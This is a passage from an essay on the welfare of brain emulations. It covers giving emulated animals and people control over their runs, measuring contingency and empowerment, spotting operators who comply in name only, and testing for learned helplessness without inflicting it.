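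The helplessness findings support control most directly for prolonged unpleasant events that the operator cannot remove. Laboratories that study pain or stress could reasonably object that a subject able to switch off every stimulus may leave them without data. Researchers who work with human volunteers already accept this risk, since volunteers can leave. Some animal trainers accept it too. Littlewood's *Challenge, choice, and control provide opportunities for animals to have a good life* describes cooperative care, in which trainers teach an animal to consent to a procedure and let it withdraw consent at any time. For example, a dog might rest its chin on a support during an examination and lift its chin to stop. An emulated mouse could learn that a virtual procedure continues only while it stands on a platform. The data would then come only from mice that stayed, perhaps because the procedure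 hurt them less, so the laboratory might underestimate the pain.

The evidence for giving animals control over daily routine, such as light, food and temperature, is weaker. The yoked experiments with food and light did not separate control from predictability, and the elderly residents in Schulz's study did as well with a known schedule as with control. An operator might therefore meet the same need with a fixed timetable and a signal before each event. Researchers also usually want every animal in an experiment to get the same light and food. Outside research there is little reason to withhold this control. An animal with unlimited food may overeat, but the operator can change what virtual food does to the virtual body.

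Control over companions is harder to provide because one emulation's control can reduce another's. One compromise is to give each emulation control over contact but not over the other's movements. Suppose two emulated rats live in rooms joined by a passage with a door at each end, and they can meet only when both doors are open. Either rat can end a meeting by closing its own door. If the other rat's door is open half the time, the contingency between opening a door and having company is 0.5. This arrangement could still go wrong for a social species, because a frightened rat might keep its door shut for weeks and lose the company that would have calmed it.

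### Control over the run itself

An operator can pause an emulation, change its speed, copy it, reset it to an earlier state or shut it down. Laboratory animals never face most of these interventions, so the helplessness experiments give little guidance on them.

If the operator freezes the brain and its world together, neither changes during the pause, so an emulated mouse living alone has nothing to notice or control. But a human emulation with friends outside could return to find that a month had passed. Operators could not promise never to pause a run, since hardware fails and needs maintenance, but they could give notice. Giving an emulation a pause button would not protect it from unpleasant events. A noise, for example, would still be playing when the run resumed. Speed matters too, because a human emulation running at a tenth of natural speed would struggle to hold a conversation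 with people outside.

Human emulations may care a great deal about whether copies of them exist, though emulated mice presumably would not. Letting human emulations copy themselves would be risky, because someone has to pay for the hardware each copy needs. A right to refuse copying would cost much less, but it would deprive researchers of the perfectly matched subjects that make emulations attractive to them.

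A reset erases everything the emulation has learned since the saved state. An emulated mouse would forget which lever stops the noise and lose any protection it had gained from using the lever, but it would also lose the after-effects of a night with a stuck alarm. A reset could therefore help or harm the mouse, which cannot weigh the benefit against the harm. An emulated person could weigh them, and some people might ask for a reset that others would regard as losing part of their lives.

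An emulation can leave by stopping or by moving to another operator's computer. MercatorNet quotes Sandberg's argument that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a biological person, it is also wrong to pull the plug on that person's emulation. He warns that this could leave society with many emulation "patients". An operator who saves the emulation's final state can restart it later, so stopping need not be as final as death. That makes requests to stop easier to grant, but someone could also restart the person against their wishes.

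Moving would give an emulation the most protection from a bad operator, and Chomanski's proposed market in protection depends on it. It would also create the greatest security problems. A thief who intercepted the transfer would have complete power over the person, and an emulated employee could take an employer's secrets along. An operator could address the risk to secrets with the kind of contracts that bind human employees. For an emulated mouse, someone else would have to decide when to move it.

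The closest existing practice involves language models, not emulations. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic let two of its models end persistently abusive chats as a last resort, according to its *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025). Anthropic was highly uncertain whether the models have any moral status, but took this step as a precaution with few downsides.

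### Measuring contingency

An inspector can begin without running a brain, so nobody suffers during the test. The world program accepts motor commands from any source, so a short script can press the virtual button at random moments and record whether the noise ends. The timing must be random because the inspector has to intervene on the actions, not just read the logs of a past run. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction to a measure of control called empowerment, make the same point about causal influence in general. Logs could not show that a copy had lived through a recorded hour, because they would match the original's logs exactly.

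The script shows how the world responds to a press, but not whether the emulated brain's own commands reach the button. To check that, the inspector can vary the room's response while the brain is running. Suppose an emulated person presses the button 400 times over several weeks, and the software ignores a random tenth of the presses. The noise ends within ten seconds after 324 of the 360 presses that count and after 8 of the 40 ignored presses. The contingency is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, with a margin of error of about 0.13. Because the software picks the ignored presses at random, they come at similar moments to the others, so something like a drop in pitch cannot create a false contingency.

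The test takes away some control. While it runs, a press works 83% of the time instead of 90%, and the person's actual contingency falls to 0.63. Ignoring half the presses would cut the margin of error to about 0.07 but would also halve the person's control. The live test is worth some temporary loss of control because an operator could write a world that detects the inspector's script and behaves well only for the script.

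### Empowerment

Each contingency covers one action and one outcome, and an emulated body can do thousands of things. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a single number for the whole. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its later sensations. Information theorists call this quantity the capacity of a channel, and here the channel runs from the actions to the senses:

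empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a later sensation S. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action A is known. If actions largely determine what the agent senses, knowing the action removes most of the uncertainty, and the difference between the two is large. Taking the maximum makes the formula measure what the agent could do, regardless of what it usually does. When each action has only one result, the formula gives the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about.

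| Room | Calculation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Four buttons with four different results | log₂ 4 | 2 bits |
| Four buttons, two of which do the same thing | log₂ 3 | 1.58 bits |
| A recording that plays on whatever the subject does | log₂ 1 | 0 bits |
| A two-way light switch that misfires one time in ten | 1 − 0.47 | 0.53 bits |

For the last row, suppose the subject chooses each position of the switch half the time. The light is then on half the time, which gives one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the position leaves a 90% chance of one result and a 10% chance of the other, so the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or 0.47 bits.

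Of the wall buttons described earlier, the working button (contingency 0.7) gives about 0.40 bits of empowerment, the backward button (contingency −0.5) about 0.22, and the dead button 0. For one action and one yes-or-no outcome, empowerment is zero exactly when contingency is zero.

Empowerment can also be calculated for sequences of actions. In the maze that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent can stay where it is or move one square north, south, east or west. In five steps it can reach any of 61 squares on open floor, which gives 5.9 bits of empowerment, but only 11 squares in a corridor one square wide, which gives 3.5 bits. Confinement therefore lowers empowerment even if no door is locked.

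An inspector should check that the method for measuring empowerment gives zero when there is no control. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) warns against confusing motion with control, and calculates empowerment for a simulated system that changes constantly but allows only one action. The result is zero over one, two and three steps. A constantly changing virtual world would also score zero if its inhabitant could do only one thing.

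The result also depends on which sensations the inspector counts. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It does if the feel of the hand counts, but not if only the visible page does. An emulated person who can look around a room scores high on all sensations together, even if nothing she does affects the noise. To check an agency requirement, the inspector therefore has to restrict the calculation to the named outcome. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future an agent seeks to control, and adds random noise to the sensor to keep the capacity finite. An inspector would need to add random noise too, because software can register differences in brightness far too small for an emulated eye to notice, and the calculation would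 otherwise count each as another result.

#### What empowerment leaves out

The measure has some connection to helplessness. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites Seligman's work among its motivations, along with experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when it was high. But empowerment ignores whether the subject wants any of the results, as Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, an animal that lives in the dark and can produce a flash visible to its own eyes gains empowerment whether or not the flash is useful to it.

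Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how badly this can go wrong. One interface can have far higher empowerment than another because it offers influence over things that serve no goal, while the other would let a person reach every goal they might have. They compare empowerment with a measure of power based on attaining goals:

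power = log₂ of the sum, over all candidate goals, of (probability of attaining the goal)^ζ

In the simplest case in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a person who can choose among *k* goals and be sure of attaining any of them scores log₂ *k*. The exponent ζ, applied to each goal's probability of success, is usually greater than 1, which favours reliable success. With ζ = 2, four goals that each succeed half the time score log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0, the same as one certain goal.

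Imagine an emulated person with four wishes, for quiet, brighter light, food and a call to a friend.

| Room | Empowerment | Power to attain her wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Four buttons that do what their labels say | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Four buttons that change the wallpaper | 2 bits | None |
| Four buttons with the labels swapped | 2 bits | None, while she trusts the labels |
| No buttons, and a timer grants every wish | 0 bits | 2 bits |

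The wallpaper room would satisfy a rule based only on empowerment, and the timer room would satisfy one based only on attained wishes, even though its inhabitant controls nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a statistic that compares how often people get what they pursue with how often they would get it by chance, and a rule using it would reject the timer room. In their simulations of random environments, the different measures agreed on which situation was best about half the time.

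Measuring whether a subject gets what it wants requires a list of its wishes, and an operator who writes the list can fill it with things the room already provides. A human emulation can write her own list, but the operator would have to find out by experiment what a mouse wants. A sensible check would establish what the subject wants, measure the contingency between its actions and each of those outcomes, and use empowerment only to find rooms where actions have no effect.

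### Complying in name only

An operator could satisfy the wording of a rule with buttons for trivial things. Drewsen's macaques, for example, pressed buttons to turn music on and off but gained no clear benefit from doing so, and counting presses would not reveal this. A low count can also mislead. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* describes capuchins that chose between two icons, where an icon they ignored shrank until it vanished. The monkeys sometimes chose the one they liked less to keep it available. Rarely used controls can therefore matter, and an inspector learns more from how hard an animal will work to keep a control than from how often it uses one.

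Control learned as a habit is harder to spot, because the subject uses the button competently. Female rats turned the wheel as well as males did but gained no protection. An inspector could check whether a fully fed mouse still presses for food, which is a sign of habit. In an emulation, the inspector could also read activity in the goal-directed and habit regions of the striatum without surgery. If the habit region dominates, the operator could try a device in which greater effort brings faster relief.

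Slow responses can make a working button nearly useless. In the shuttle box, a delay of about a second was a problem only for previously shocked rats, so delay does the most harm to the subjects that most need control. The rule should measure delay in the subject's time, because a mouse running at ten times natural speed experiences a server's tenth of a second as a full second.

An operator can also attach a penalty that stops anyone from using a working control, as when experimenters told students that taking off their headphones would disqualify them. Or the operator can disconnect the control after the inspection. Cortisol rose in Hanson and colleagues' monkeys when their lever stopped working, so a temporary button might be worse than none. Unannounced inspections would help, as would a rule that fixes in advance how long each control must last. If an operator has to withdraw a control,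 removing it may be kinder than leaving it in place but disconnected. Rats that lost control in a different apparatus kept their protection, but nobody has directly compared the two ways of withdrawing control.

Copying allows a form of cheating that no animal laboratory could use. Suppose an emulated mouse steps off the platform, and so ends a painful procedure, in nine runs out of ten. An operator could restart it from the saved state with fresh random numbers until it stayed. Ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one run in which the mouse stayed, and the operator could show the inspector only that run. A rule would have to require operators to record every run, including abandoned ones.

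### Testing for helplessness without causing it

A room could pass all of these checks and still fail to protect its inhabitant. The triadic design would settle whether the room protects it, and the design would work better with an emulation than with living animals. An experimenter would save the state of an emulated rat's brain and start three copies from it, one for each condition. Seligman and Maier needed eight dogs in each group because dogs differ. The three copies would start out identical, so only the treatment or random numbers in the software could make them differ a day later. Testing one trio would show what control did for this rat, but not how other rats vary.

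The experiment would also inflict the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), on the protection of animals used in science, lists inescapable electric shock to produce learned helplessness as an example of a severe procedure. The directive doesn't cover software, but under the principle of assuming the most, an experimenter should treat the emulated yoked rat as undergoing a severe procedure too.

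Researchers may have a strong incentive to run the experiment anyway. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to test how emulations behave in a body and respond to controlled interventions, as well as how well they predict neural activity. Helplessness suits these tests well, because experimenters already know how it changes when they silence or excite particular parts of a male rat's brain.

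A respectable argument for running it is the suggestion, reported by Live Science, that virtual animals could replace real ones in research. Suppose the alternative is an experiment with eight yoked living rats, and there is a 1% chance that an emulated rat can suffer. The expected harm from one yoked copy is then 1/800 of the harm from the living-rat experiment. The advantage disappears at 800 yoked copies, which a laboratory with cheap computing could run in an afternoon. The argument also assumes that the emulation is accurate enough to stand in for the rats, which many of these experiments would be trying to find out.

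Resetting the copies afterwards would remove the after-effects but would not solve the problem, because the yoked copy would still have been shocked. One question raised in BioEdge is whether an emulated being is really dead if identical copies survive. In this case the yoked copy would no longer have an identical twin, because the shocks would have changed it.

Milder tests could answer part of the question. Rules for living animals separate mild procedures from moderate ones partly by whether the animal has control. In a comparison of severity scales, Norecopa's *Aversive learning, conditioned avoidance behaviour and conflict tests* classes brief unpleasant stimuli as mild if the animal can avoid them, and stimuli as moderate if the animal cannot escape or avoid them and they cause moderate distress. Emulation allows even milder tests than these.

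1. Run only the model of the dorsal raphe nucleus, with artificial input in place of a shock, and see whether its receptors lose their sensitivity after a long burst. A single small cluster of neurons is a much less likely sufferer than a whole brain, though nobody can put the chance at zero.
2. Run the whole brain, but give every copy control. In male rats, serotonin rises only briefly during shocks they can stop. If an emulated rat learns to stop a faint, brief shock and its serotonin stays high anyway, control is probably not protecting it. No copy has to be yoked.
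3. Make the scene unresponsive for a minute or two without anything painful, then restore it, as Duque and colleagues did with zebrafish larvae. The test shows whether the emulation notices the loss of control and returns to normal afterwards.
4. Let the emulation choose between a room where it controls the light and a room where the light follows its own earlier choices. A consistent preference for the first room would suggest that it values control itself.

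The next step could be an open field test, in which an experimenter watches how an animal explores an unfamiliar space. *Annex VIII Severity Classification of Procedures* lists it among the mild procedures, and Joffe and colleagues used a similar test on rats raised with control.

None of these steps shows what a hundred inescapable shocks would do to the whole emulated brain. A faint shock may not excite the raphe enough to engage the circuit, and an isolated cluster of neurons lacks the inputs it would receive in a living rat. The milder tests can show that the circuit for helplessness is present and working, but researchers would still have to infer the effect of the hundred shocks from living rats.

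A rule does not need more than that if it puts the burden of proof on the operator. It could presume that a copy of a male rat benefits from control in the ways that male rats do. An operator who wanted an exemption, perhaps because the model doesn't simulate serotonin release, could show the inspector its absence in the code without giving any shocks. The exemption would cover only the after-effects, so the operator would still have to give the rat a way to cut an unpleasant event short.
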